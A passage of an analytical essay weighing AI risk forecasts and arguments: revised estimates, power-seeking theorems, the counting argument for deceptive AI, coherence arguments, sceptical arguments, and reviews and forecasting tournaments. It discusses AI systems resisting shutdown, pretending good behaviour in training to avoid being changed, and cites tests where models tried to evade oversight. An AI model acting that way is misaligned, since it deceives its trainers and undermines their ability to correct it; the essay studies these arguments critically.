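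The table lists the main changes. "How soon" runs from the publication of the original number.

| Number | Change | Main cause | Who raised the problem, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's chance of catastrophe by 2070 | About 5% to over 10% | He gave none | Carlsmith, after 13 months |
| Cotra's median for transformative AI | About 2050 to about 2040 | Mostly judgement | Cotra and colleagues, after two years |
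| Cotra's yearly gain from better algorithms | About 30% to about 200% | Mistake and new evidence | Readers, by the time of the 2022 update or soon after; Crox measured the effect in 2025 |
| AI 2027's median for a superhuman coder | 2027 or 2028 to 2029 or 2030 | Mostly judgement, with some mistakes | The authors, after about two months; titotal, after eleven weeks |
| METR's 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 | 14.5 to 12 hours | Mistake | METR, after 11 days |
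| Cotra's 50% horizon for the end of 2026 | 24 to over 100 hours | New evidence, with some mistakes | Cotra, within about two months |

Four of these changes made AI look more dangerous or closer, and two made its progress look slower. That isn't enough to show a bias in the original estimates, particularly since three of the four upward changes are Cotra's. But it does show that mistakes can go either way, so someone who discounts AI forecasts for error can't assume that every correction would be reassuring.

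All of the mistakes were in what Ord and colleagues call the model or the calculation, such as a growth rate, a curve or a line of code. Nobody on the list revised the theory that capable planning systems tend to seek power. That theory may contain no mistakes, but the simpler explanation is that numbers such as growth rates are easier to check. METR could see that its curves were too shallow, but Carlsmith had no comparable measurement to show whether his 40% for permanent disempowerment should have been 4%.

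A long list of revisions is often a sign of careful work. Suppose two groups each publish 50 claims, of which 10 are wrong. One group publishes its code, pays people to find mistakes, and corrects eight. The other answers no critics and corrects one. Someone who counted only corrections would rate the more careful group eight times worse. AI 2027 is closer to the careful group's work, since titotal could read its code and its team paid him for finding fault with it.

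The bigger obstacle is that nobody has counted the claims that were never revised. Six revisions would be 30% of 20 published forecasts but 1% of 600. Even with that count, an unrevised forecast might be correct or might never have been checked.

If two people check the same forecast separately, they can estimate how many mistakes remain by comparing what they found. Suppose Ann finds ten mistakes and Ben finds eight, four of which Ann also found. Ben caught 40% of Ann's mistakes, so his eight are probably about 40% of the total, which would be 20. Together they have found 14, leaving about six. The estimate is too low if some mistakes are easier to notice than others, because Ann and Ben will then tend to find the same ones.

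Several people examined the AI 2027 model. *The practical value of flawed models* describes an earlier check in which its author ran the code and set the chance of the accelerating curve to about zero, but didn't notice the full extent of the problem. mambo-12345 and titotal concentrated on the same curve, but their checks weren't independent, since titotal credits mambo-12345 with inspiring him to look at it more closely.

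## AI risk arguments that were withdrawn, narrowed or refuted

None of the forecasters who revised their numbers gave up the theory that capable planning systems tend to seek power. Other people have criticised that theory directly, along with arguments that AI systems would hide their goals or behave like perfectly consistent planners.

Arguments about AI risk have had four kinds of outcome. An argument is withdrawn if its author gives it up, and narrowed if only a weaker version survives criticism. It is disputed if informed people still disagree about whether it works, and intact if critics have not refuted or weakened it.

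### Theorems about power

Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to give instrumental convergence a mathematical basis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), which they presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021.

Their theorems are about Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states. At each step an agent takes an action, moves to a new state and collects a reward. A reward function sets the reward for every state. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

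Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is the average reward, 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

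The main result comes from rearranging the rewards. Suppose an agent can end up in one of three states, one of which is shutdown, and the rewards are 3, 2 and 1. There are six ways to assign these rewards to the states. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and an optimal agent avoids shutdown in the other four. With 1,000 end states, each with a different reward, it would avoid shutdown in 99.9% of the arrangements.

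Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. If one action leads to at least as wide a range of options as another, then at least as many arrangements of any set of rewards favour the first action as favour the second. For an agent that cares about its average reward over the long run, this usually means avoiding shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, although most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring system. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised the minimum share of arrangements from half to three-quarters for one small example. They suggested that for Pac-Man only one reward function in a million might favour dying at once.

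### From optimal policies to trained systems

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that training rarely finds an optimal policy for a difficult task, but expected their main conclusions to generalise. A chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to policies that systems actually learn.

A trained system may also pursue something other than what its trainers rewarded. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes an agent whose trainers wanted it to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. A theorem about the best way to earn rewards for opening chests would not have predicted this.

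Another problem is that "most" refers to arrangements of rewards, not to how likely people are to use them. Turner and colleagues noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but thought it might be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner later criticised the paper.

Thorstad does not dispute the proofs, but he makes three objections to using them in an argument for AI risk. He says they support the wrong premise. If an AI system already wanted to take control from humanity, its resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop it, but the theorems don't show why it would want control. Power, as Turner and colleagues define it, is useful for any goal, including benefiting humanity or saving the whales. They conjectured that optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but said they did not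 yet understand when seeking power disempowers anyone else.

He also argues that the problem would be too easy to fix. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. In the example with three end states, replacing shutdown with ten Dreamland states gives 12 end states, and the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 83% of arrangements. By the original reasoning, most agents would then choose Dreamland, so people could make AI systems safe by telling them about it. If that wouldn't work because a clever agent would see that all the dreams are much alike, then the number of states is weak evidence about shutdown too.

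Thorstad's last objection is that rearranged values are irrelevant to how an agent will behave. He gives the example that he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on the two actions would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, the share of arrangements that favour a crime rises from half to three-quarters, but he is no more dangerous.

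This comparison assumes that training gives AI systems decent values about as reliably as upbringing does for people. As evidence, Thorstad reports asking the chatbot GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do while pursuing a goal, and Cappelen and colleagues cite tests in which models tried to evade oversight. It is still unclear whether training works well enough, and the theorems can't settle this because they don't model training.

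### How much of instrumental convergence survives

Before the theorems were published, Nick Bostrom argued informally in *Superintelligence* that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself and its goals, improve its own thinking, develop technology and acquire resources. Even a system whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi could use more computers, and might treat people as a threat or as raw material. He concluded, with many qualifications, that the default outcome of creating superintelligence might be existential catastrophe.

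In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that the instrumental convergence thesis conflates the claim that resources and technology would be useful to have with the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Whether pursuing them is rational also depends on the costs, risks and alternatives. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he is not going to try to become one because he values his time more than the money.

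Like Svarc, Thorstad adds that an AI risk argument needs a much stronger claim about how far AI systems would go to get power. Many people want money, but few would rob a bank to get it, and hardly any want to rule the world.

To find out how much of the thesis is true, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. He doubts that a real AI system would get its desires this way, but assumes it for the sake of argument. If Sia makes a single choice between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either one, because for any desires that favour the first, there are equally likely opposite desires that favour the second.

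When Sia has three or more options, she is slightly more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. An option with many possible results usually mixes things she likes and dislikes, so its overall value to her tends to be middling. An option with a certain result can be much better or much worse, so it is more often the best available. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia has about a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable of three options, 33% for the next and 29% for the least predictable.

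In "Instrumental Divergence", J. Dmitri Gallow examines Bostrom's claim that superintelligent AI would probably lead to existential catastrophe because many different goals require the same means, such as survival and resources. Gallow finds that a rational agent with randomly selected desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires or give it more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. Improving its own thinking might even leave more to chance, since the agent wouldn't know what it would decide afterwards. He concludes that instrumental rationality at best weakly supports Bostrom's claim.

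One of the surviving biases is also disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that an agent can change its goals without being instrumentally irrational.

### Tarsney's version

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more favourable to the thesis. He treats power as the range of results an agent can bring about, including different probabilities of the same results. His agents also have random goals, with no outcome favoured in advance. If one position offers everything another does and more, such an agent is more likely to choose it. If the better position extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

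On this definition, survival increases power, because a living agent can choose to do nothing, as a dead one must, but also has other options. Tarsney admits that this involves some idealisation. It also seems to conflict with Gallow's finding about survival. One likely reason is that Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, so doing nothing while alive can count as the same outcome as being dead. Gallow allows Sia to care about her own choices and their immediate consequences, so the two can differ. Neither approach is obviously right for a real AI system.

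Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither position offers everything the other does. Tarsney proves that no general ranking of positions by power can always predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 50%, leaving the rest at about 17% each. The table shows the chance that the agent gets an outcome it likes.

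| Agent's goals | Can rule out one outcome | Can make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Likes every outcome except one | 100% | 83% |
| Likes only one outcome | 33% | 50% |

Which position gives an agent more useful power depends on how easy the agent is to please. An agent that is easy to please should choose the first position, and one that is hard to please should choose the second.

The prediction is much stronger when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. Nearly every agent in Tarsney's model would want such power, unless it already expected to do very well or the cost of trying was very high. If advanced AI systems instead have to live among many others of similar strength, the thesis predicts little about them. Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point in reply to Svarc, who observed that nations often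 have conflicting goals without destroying each other. They argue that peace between nations depends partly on deterrence, and that people might have no way to deter an AI system vastly more powerful than they are.

Tarsney also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza and each would defer to whatever the others suggest, each of them has complete power over the toppings. He thinks power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer, but leaves the details to future work. He says he found a "non-trivial grain of truth" in the thesis, and he does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. Cappelen and colleagues, who rely on instrumental convergence in their own case for AI risk, accept that its exact force "remains under investigation".

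### Counting the goals that fit the training data

Trainers judge an AI system mainly by its behaviour. A system that shares their goals will behave well in training, but so may a system with quite different goals, if it realises that people would otherwise change it. According to the counting argument, a trained system that behaves well is probably deceiving people, because far more goals would give it a reason to pretend than would match what the trainers intended.

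Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, and Carlsmith have both used the argument that training may produce a deceptive AI because many more deceptive goals than honest ones fit the training data equally well. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected to it in 2024. The chance of deception depends on how likely training is to produce each goal, as well as on how many goals there are. If there are one honest goal and 999 deceptive ones, all equally likely, the chance of deception is 99.9%. If training is a thousand times as likely to produce the honest goal as any particular deceptive one, the chance falls to about 50%, and if it is a million times as likely, the chance is about 0.1%.

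The number of goals also depends on how people describe them. "Make paperclips" and "make paperclips on weekdays" could be two deceptive goals or variations on one, and "help people" can be divided just as finely. Splitting one possibility into a thousand similar ones shouldn't make it a thousand times as likely. Thorstad's Dreamland example raises the same difficulty, though he was not discussing this argument.

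Gallow thinks it is reasonable to suspect that an AI system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have any of the countless other possible desires. The agent that learned to want keys shows that training can still produce a slightly different desire, but wanting keys is very different from plotting against its trainers.

A defender could drop the counting argument and still argue that people should take the possibility of deception seriously unless there is some other reason to think that training strongly favours the intended goals. That is easier to defend than the claim that deception is likely. Good behaviour in training is poor evidence against deception, because a system that was pretending would behave well too. Thorstad, who is sceptical of the wider case for catastrophe, agrees that a system planning to disempower humanity would have no reason to admit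 it.

### Coherence theorems

Some arguments about AI systems assume that a capable agent will maximise expected utility, which means choosing the option whose possible outcomes have the highest total value when each is weighted by its probability. The coherence argument, which Tarsney traces to a 2015 essay by Yudkowsky, is meant to justify this assumption. According to this argument, agents that do not maximise expected utility can end up with sure losses, and training penalises losses, so a sufficiently well-trained agent will behave like an expected utility maximiser.

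The standard example is an agent with circular preferences. It prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple. Someone who holds all three fruits can charge the agent a penny for each swap. After three swaps, the agent has the fruit it started with and three fewer pennies.

This shows that a particular series of offers would exploit the agent, but not that the agent will ever receive those offers, and training can only penalise losses that actually happen. An agent might also avoid the loss without changing its preferences. Gallow describes a theory called resolute choice, in which an agent picks the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it. Such an agent could still prefer each fruit to the next in a circle but refuse the first swap, because it sees that all three swaps would lose it three pennies and gain it nothing.

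Agents that do maximise expected utility can also suffer avoidable losses. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia wants only paperclips. Yesterday an infallible predictor gave her 100 paperclips if it foresaw that she would hand over one at the second stage of a game. At the first stage, she can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning what it predicted.

Suppose Sia makes each decision as it comes, always choosing the option she would be most glad to learn she had chosen. She knows that if she learned the prediction, she would keep her last paperclip, and that the predictor would have foreseen this and given her nothing. So she pays 90 paperclips to stay ignorant, then hands over one more, and ends up with nine. If she could commit to a plan, she would skip the first payment, make the second and finish with 99. Gallow uses the case to explain rival theories of choice, and infallible predictors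 are rare, but it shows that maximising expected utility at every step doesn't always protect an agent from needless losses.

Tarsney says he is sceptical of the coherence argument and refers readers to critical appraisals by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales. But he assumes expected utility maximisation in his own proofs because it is the standard assumption in the field. If it is wrong for real AI systems, his results about power may not apply to them. Thorstad notes that many arguments that AI systems will pursue whatever is useful to them make the same assumption. One mistake about how AI systems choose could therefore undermine several arguments.

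### Sceptical arguments that fail

People who doubt that AI could cause an existential catastrophe make bad arguments too. Swoboda and colleagues examined the three skeptical arguments that they thought were most popular in the media. They rewrote each as premises and a conclusion, then tested the premises.

The distraction argument is that talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some competition for attention, but they found little evidence of distraction. California's governor, for example, signed several bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. Even if the argument were sound, it would be a reason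 to talk less about existential risk, not to think the risk is small.

The argument from human frailty holds that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, foolish or malicious. On this view, society already has good reasons to guard against those failings, so nobody needs to spend much on studying superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that researchers working separately might create a danger together without any of them being careless. A defender could call that a collective human failing. But if every technological disaster counts as human frailty, the premise is true by definition and doesn't help identify what to fix. Working out which failings matter most might itself require studying the extreme scenarios.

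The third argument is that humanity would have many chances to intervene before AI could destroy it. People would have to build a superintelligence, automate the economy, give the system access to weapons and then fail to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues think later interventions would fail, because a superintelligence could copy itself, hack into weapons systems and manipulate people. They think it is more promising to intervene when deciding whether to build one. But people might not recognise a dangerous system in time, and competing companies might not agree to stop. No leading lab joined a six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023.

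The paper's case against the later checkpoints depends on Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain, including persuasion and planning. It follows almost immediately that people would struggle to stop such a system. The definition leaves open whether weaker systems would come first and give people some practice. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

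Swoboda and colleagues say they reconstructed a plausible version of each argument and were less concerned with exactly what any critic meant. They also chose the arguments for their popularity, so the failure of those arguments doesn't tell us much about more careful sceptical work, such as Katja Grace's list of gaps in the case for AI risk.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the checkpoints argument in 2016, when he asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI system trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. But by 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though he was more worried about malicious people than about superintelligence.

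### Sorting the outcomes

The table includes one more case. The AI 2027 team agreed to drop its claim that quicker model releases were evidence of faster progress.

| Argument | Outcome | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems of Turner and colleagues | Intact | Proofs about optimal policies in simplified worlds |
| Use of those theorems to predict how trained systems behave | Disputed | A reason to ask whether training favours power-seeking |
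| AI systems with almost any goal will pursue power | Narrowed | Power is often useful, and most tempting to an agent that could get nearly all of it |
| Most goals that fit the training data lead to deception | Disputed | Good behaviour in training does not rule out deception |
| Capable agents must maximise expected utility | Disputed | Some inconsistent agents would lose out in some series of trades |
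| Quicker releases show faster progress | Withdrawn | Nothing |
| Talk of existential risk distracts from present harms | Narrowed | There may be some competition for attention |
| Guarding against human failings is enough | Narrowed | It would prevent many serious harms |
| People will have many chances to stop AI | Narrowed | The best chance comes before anyone builds a superintelligence |

Classifying the outcomes takes judgement. The three sceptical arguments count as narrowed because Swoboda and colleagues left a weaker version of each standing, though the people who made those arguments may disagree. Someone who thinks only the strong version of instrumental convergence matters might call that argument refuted.

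### Why these cases give no error rate

Six of the nine rows are arguments that AI poses a risk. If only a withdrawn argument counts as unsound, one of the six failed (17%). Including the narrowed argument raises the share to 33%, and including the disputed ones raises it to 83%. These figures count the theorems and the conclusions people draw from them as two arguments. Counting them as one disputed argument would raise the last figure to 100%.

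Whether a narrowed argument is sound depends on the conclusion drawn from it. For example, instrumental convergence may be a sound argument that a powerful AI system might resist shutdown, but not that catastrophe is the default outcome.

The larger problem, which better definitions wouldn't solve, is that these arguments are well known because critics wrote about them. Suppose people have made 200 AI risk arguments, 20 of them unsound, and critics have examined 25, including all 20 unsound ones. Anyone who looked only at the examined arguments would find an 80% error rate when the true rate was 10%. The bias could also go the other way, because critics prefer influential arguments, which may be better than average, and ignore many poor ones. There are also very few cases. Even if someone had picked four arguments at random and found two unsound, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere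 from about 7% to 93%.

To estimate an error rate, researchers would have to choose the arguments before knowing which had held up. They could list every AI risk argument in reports, papers, books and major forums from a fixed period, such as the years before 2020, and draw 100 at random. They would count versions of the same argument once, so that frequently repeated arguments would not dominate the result. They would also record what each argument originally claimed, so that nobody could later defend it by weakening its conclusion. If 30 of the 100 turned out to be unsound, the true rate would probably be between about 21% and 39%.

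Several judges, some worried about AI and some sceptical, would need to assess each argument independently. They would record which arguments they could not settle, because leaving those out would make the rate look more certain than it is. If they found 20 of 100 arguments unsound, 50 sound and 30 in dispute, the researchers could report only that 20% to 50% were unsound. Judging sceptical arguments the same way would show whether one side makes more mistakes than the other.

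## How much checking AI risk arguments have received

The best-known argument for AI risk, Carlsmith's report, has had more reviewers than most journal articles get, and forecasters have spent months debating its conclusion with money at stake. Many forum posts about AI risk have not been vetted, and people who expect AI risk arguments to fail more often than published science often assume that none of the arguments have been.

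### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, asked a range of people to review his draft. Carlsmith (2021) posted the reviews with his replies in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* and later added two more. Twelve reviews are public. Four of the reviewers are philosophers (Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace), and most of the others worked on AI risk or had written about it. An economist also wrote a review but declined to publish it.

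The reviewers gave their own probabilities for the premises and for an existential catastrophe by 2070.

| Reviewer | Catastrophe by 2070 | A main point of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Over 77% | Expects AI sooner, and an incompetent response to it |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | Expects AI around 2030, perhaps without useful warnings |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | Thinks the report underrates the danger of having many developers |
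| Ben Levinstein | 12% | Wants more on the balance of power between safe and unsafe AI |
| Neel Nanda | 9% | Wants more on biased decisions to deploy AI |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | Is more hopeful about avoiding very costly failures |
| David Wallace | 2% | Suspects that building such systems requires understanding their goals |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | Expects warnings to prevent very costly failures |
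| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | Thinks people could correct most failures |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | Doubts instrumental convergence as Carlsmith states it |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Under 0.001% | Has doubts about how Carlsmith defines the systems |
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | Wants a positive argument for instrumental convergence |

The highest estimate is almost four million times the lowest. The median is just under 3%, not far from Carlsmith's 5%, and eight of the twelve estimates fall within his range of 0.1% to 40%. But a reader of only one of these reviews could have concluded that catastrophe was likely or practically impossible, depending on the review.

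Review did not bring agreement, but it doesn't have to, since a journal's reviewer can recommend a well-reasoned paper while rejecting its conclusion. Most of these reviewers disagreed with Carlsmith about how likely his premises were, which is different from finding his argument unsound. Garfinkel, Thorstad and Wallace came closer to that, because they questioned the theory behind the premises.

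The reviews had little visible effect on the argument. Seven of the ten reviews that were public by May 2022 put the risk below 5%, yet that month Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10%. His 2024 revision of the public version fixed a typo and a broken link and added links to the reviews. A journal might have made him answer the objections in the text.

### Asking people who are good at forecasting

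Most of the reviewers were specialists of some kind. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, also recruited 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events a year or two ahead. The superforecasters first answered alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform and updated their forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith compares their answers with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

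The table shows both next to the range among ten of the twelve reviewers. It leaves out Soares, who merged several premises, and the anonymous computer scientist, who skipped one premise and may have misread another.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Ten reviewers | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build the systems by 2070 | 65% | 10–90% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to deploy them | 80% | 20–90% | 90% |
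| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 0.1–80% | 58% |
| 4. Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10–95% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 0.5–95% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50–98% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.00002–65% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. Multiplying their medians for the first four premises gives a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, compared with his 14%. They disagreed with him mainly about whether such a disaster would lead to permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith put the chance of that at 40%, and the superforecasters put it at 5%.

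The fifth premise also has the widest range among the reviewers, but only because of Thorstad's 0.5% estimate. Without that estimate, its range is 20–95%, and the fourth premise has the widest range.

Carlsmith lowered his confidence slightly. The superforecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure that skill at short-term forecasting carried over to 2070. He had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people worry less than he does. He thought the sixth premise was largely a question of ethics, which gave him even less reason to defer to forecasters. But he accepted that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, their lower numbers had to make him less worried.

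### Paying people to change each other's minds

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease. Participants could win bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other people's forecasts, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

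The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

The debate may not have been very good. Participants who commented on the announcement complained of slow exchanges with anonymous teammates. One said feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the question. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

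In their peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

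The forecasts were not independent of earlier arguments either. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The background reading on AI included seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%. A commenter suspected that the experts had stayed close to that number.

In a separate survey of the public, people who stated extinction risks as odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The two groups also saw different examples, so it isn't clear how much of the gap was due to the format. An employee of the institute thought experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible, but commenters pointed out that a much smaller effect could still matter a great deal.

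In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute has since checked 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against what happened. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. It did reach that standard. But participants who did better on the 38 questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction, so their records can't show which side to believe.

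### Eight weeks on one disagreement

The institute then recruited a smaller group for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls in 2023. The group had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

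The participants also looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would narrow the gap. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics doubted that theoretical arguments with several steps were much use for forecasting, but said that demonstrations on real systems would change their minds. The worried group put more weight on theoretical arguments. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, the two groups were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

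One commenter thought that an argument's failure to persuade smart people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against it. But these sceptics distrusted multi-step arguments in general and had not found a mistake in this one, so their doubt is only weak evidence about whether its steps were sound.

### Surveys of opinion in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked for the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave estimates for two hypothetical scenarios.

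| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that, without either assumption, the experts' figures were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a similar catastrophe a 12% chance by 2100, and superforecasters gave it about 2%. The panels were different, so the difference between their forecasts isn't good evidence of a trend.

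Surveys like these are useful for learning what experts believe, but they don't vet the arguments, because a panellist can give a probability without having read any particular one. Narayanan and Kapoor reposted their 2024 essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* because they thought the newer estimates were no more rigorous. Narayanan advises the panel and thinks it is extremely valuable, but he doesn't think anyone has a validated method for this particular question.

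### Prizes and forum comments

Open Philanthropy tried paying for criticism. In March 2023 it announced a contest for essays that would influence its views on either how likely artificial general intelligence was by 2043, or how likely an existential catastrophe from losing control of such a system was, assuming somebody had built one by 2070 (Schukraft and Favaloro 2023). It offered $225,000 for six winning entries, with first prizes of $50,000.

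Schukraft reports 135 submissions in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The winners included Zach Freitas-Groff, who collected reference classes for AI catastrophe, and Quintin Pope, who later criticised the counting argument with Nora Belrose. The Forecasting Research Institute received a separate $75,000 for its work on the tournament.

Few journal reviewers are paid, so the contest's prize money was an unusually strong incentive to find something wrong. But the judges rewarded essays for changing their beliefs in either direction, and an essay could do that without exposing a mistake. The judges also worked for Open Philanthropy, whose views the essays challenged. A commenter on the announcement (Open Philanthropy, 2023) asked how far the organisation's views had moved. Jason Schukraft, who helped run the contest, replied that he wouldn't interpret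 the winning entries as moving the judges "a ton", and that Open Philanthropy's staff held a variety of opinions.

Criticism on forums is free and sometimes works better. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its expert panel, its report gave 23% as the probability of a "rapid" scenario for AI. Readers noticed that this number was the panellists' average prediction of what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched that scenario. The institute corrected the wording, and a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* gave much of the credit to titotal, who had also found the problem with AI 2027's growth curve.

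In both cases a reader could show exactly what was wrong, and the people responsible agreed. Nobody has settled an argument about Carlsmith's third premise that way. Forum critics also choose what to read, so a little-known argument may get no criticism.

### Arguments that reached journals

Parts of the case for AI risk and some criticisms of it have been through peer review. NeurIPS accepted Turner and colleagues' theorems in 2021. *Philosophical Studies* later published *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, which disputes one claim about how agents treat their goals. The *International Journal of Forecasting* published the tournament paper in 2025.

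The reviewers of these papers did not have to judge a whole chain of premises ending in catastrophe. The NeurIPS reviewers could check Turner and colleagues' proofs, but publication did not end the dispute over what the theorems imply for trained systems.

Journals don't usually publish their reviews, so outsiders can rarely tell whether review changed a paper. The tournament paper is a partial exception. The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, had commented on an earlier version, and it asked the AI model Claude to compare the versions. Claude judged that some changes might reflect the evaluators' comments, but that the authors had not adopted several major suggestions, such as further statistical analysis. The Unjournal acknowledged that Claude or the evaluators could be wrong, and it has an interest in showing that its evaluations matter. At most, this suggests that review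 led to minor improvements in the paper.

### Would a reviewer notice a false premise?

Medical journals have tested their reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts, and the reviewers usually missed most of them. A trained reader should recognise such errors, which included flawed ways of assigning patients to treatments. A mistaken premise about advanced AI is harder to catch because there may be no agreed way to recognise it.

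The reviews of Carlsmith's argument offer a rough test of journal peer review. Instrumental convergence is the part of his argument that critics have since narrowed most clearly, and two of the twelve reviewers, Garfinkel and Thorstad, made it one of their main objections. A journal that picked three of the twelve at random would have had about a 45% chance of including at least one of those two. The true chance of getting the objection could be higher, because other reviewers may have raised it less prominently. But the objection might not have changed the argument, since Carlsmith kept the premise.

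In the earlier example, 20% of manuscripts had a serious flaw and reviewers caught half of those, so 11% of published papers were flawed. If reviewers catch only a fifth, because the flaws are mistaken premises, the figure is 17%. Without peer review it would be 20%, which is nine percentage points higher than in the first case and three higher than in the second.

The lack of peer review is therefore a weak reason to allow for much more error in conceptual arguments, and hardly a reason at all in Carlsmith's case. A minor argument that nobody has reviewed, on a forum that few critics read, deserves more suspicion. Published science and AI risk arguments differ more in how they can be checked after publication. SCORE could choose a psychology paper and run the study again, whereas 22 people spent eight weeks on AI risk and had to leave most of their disagreement for later evidence to settle.

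## Which claims have been tested on real AI systems

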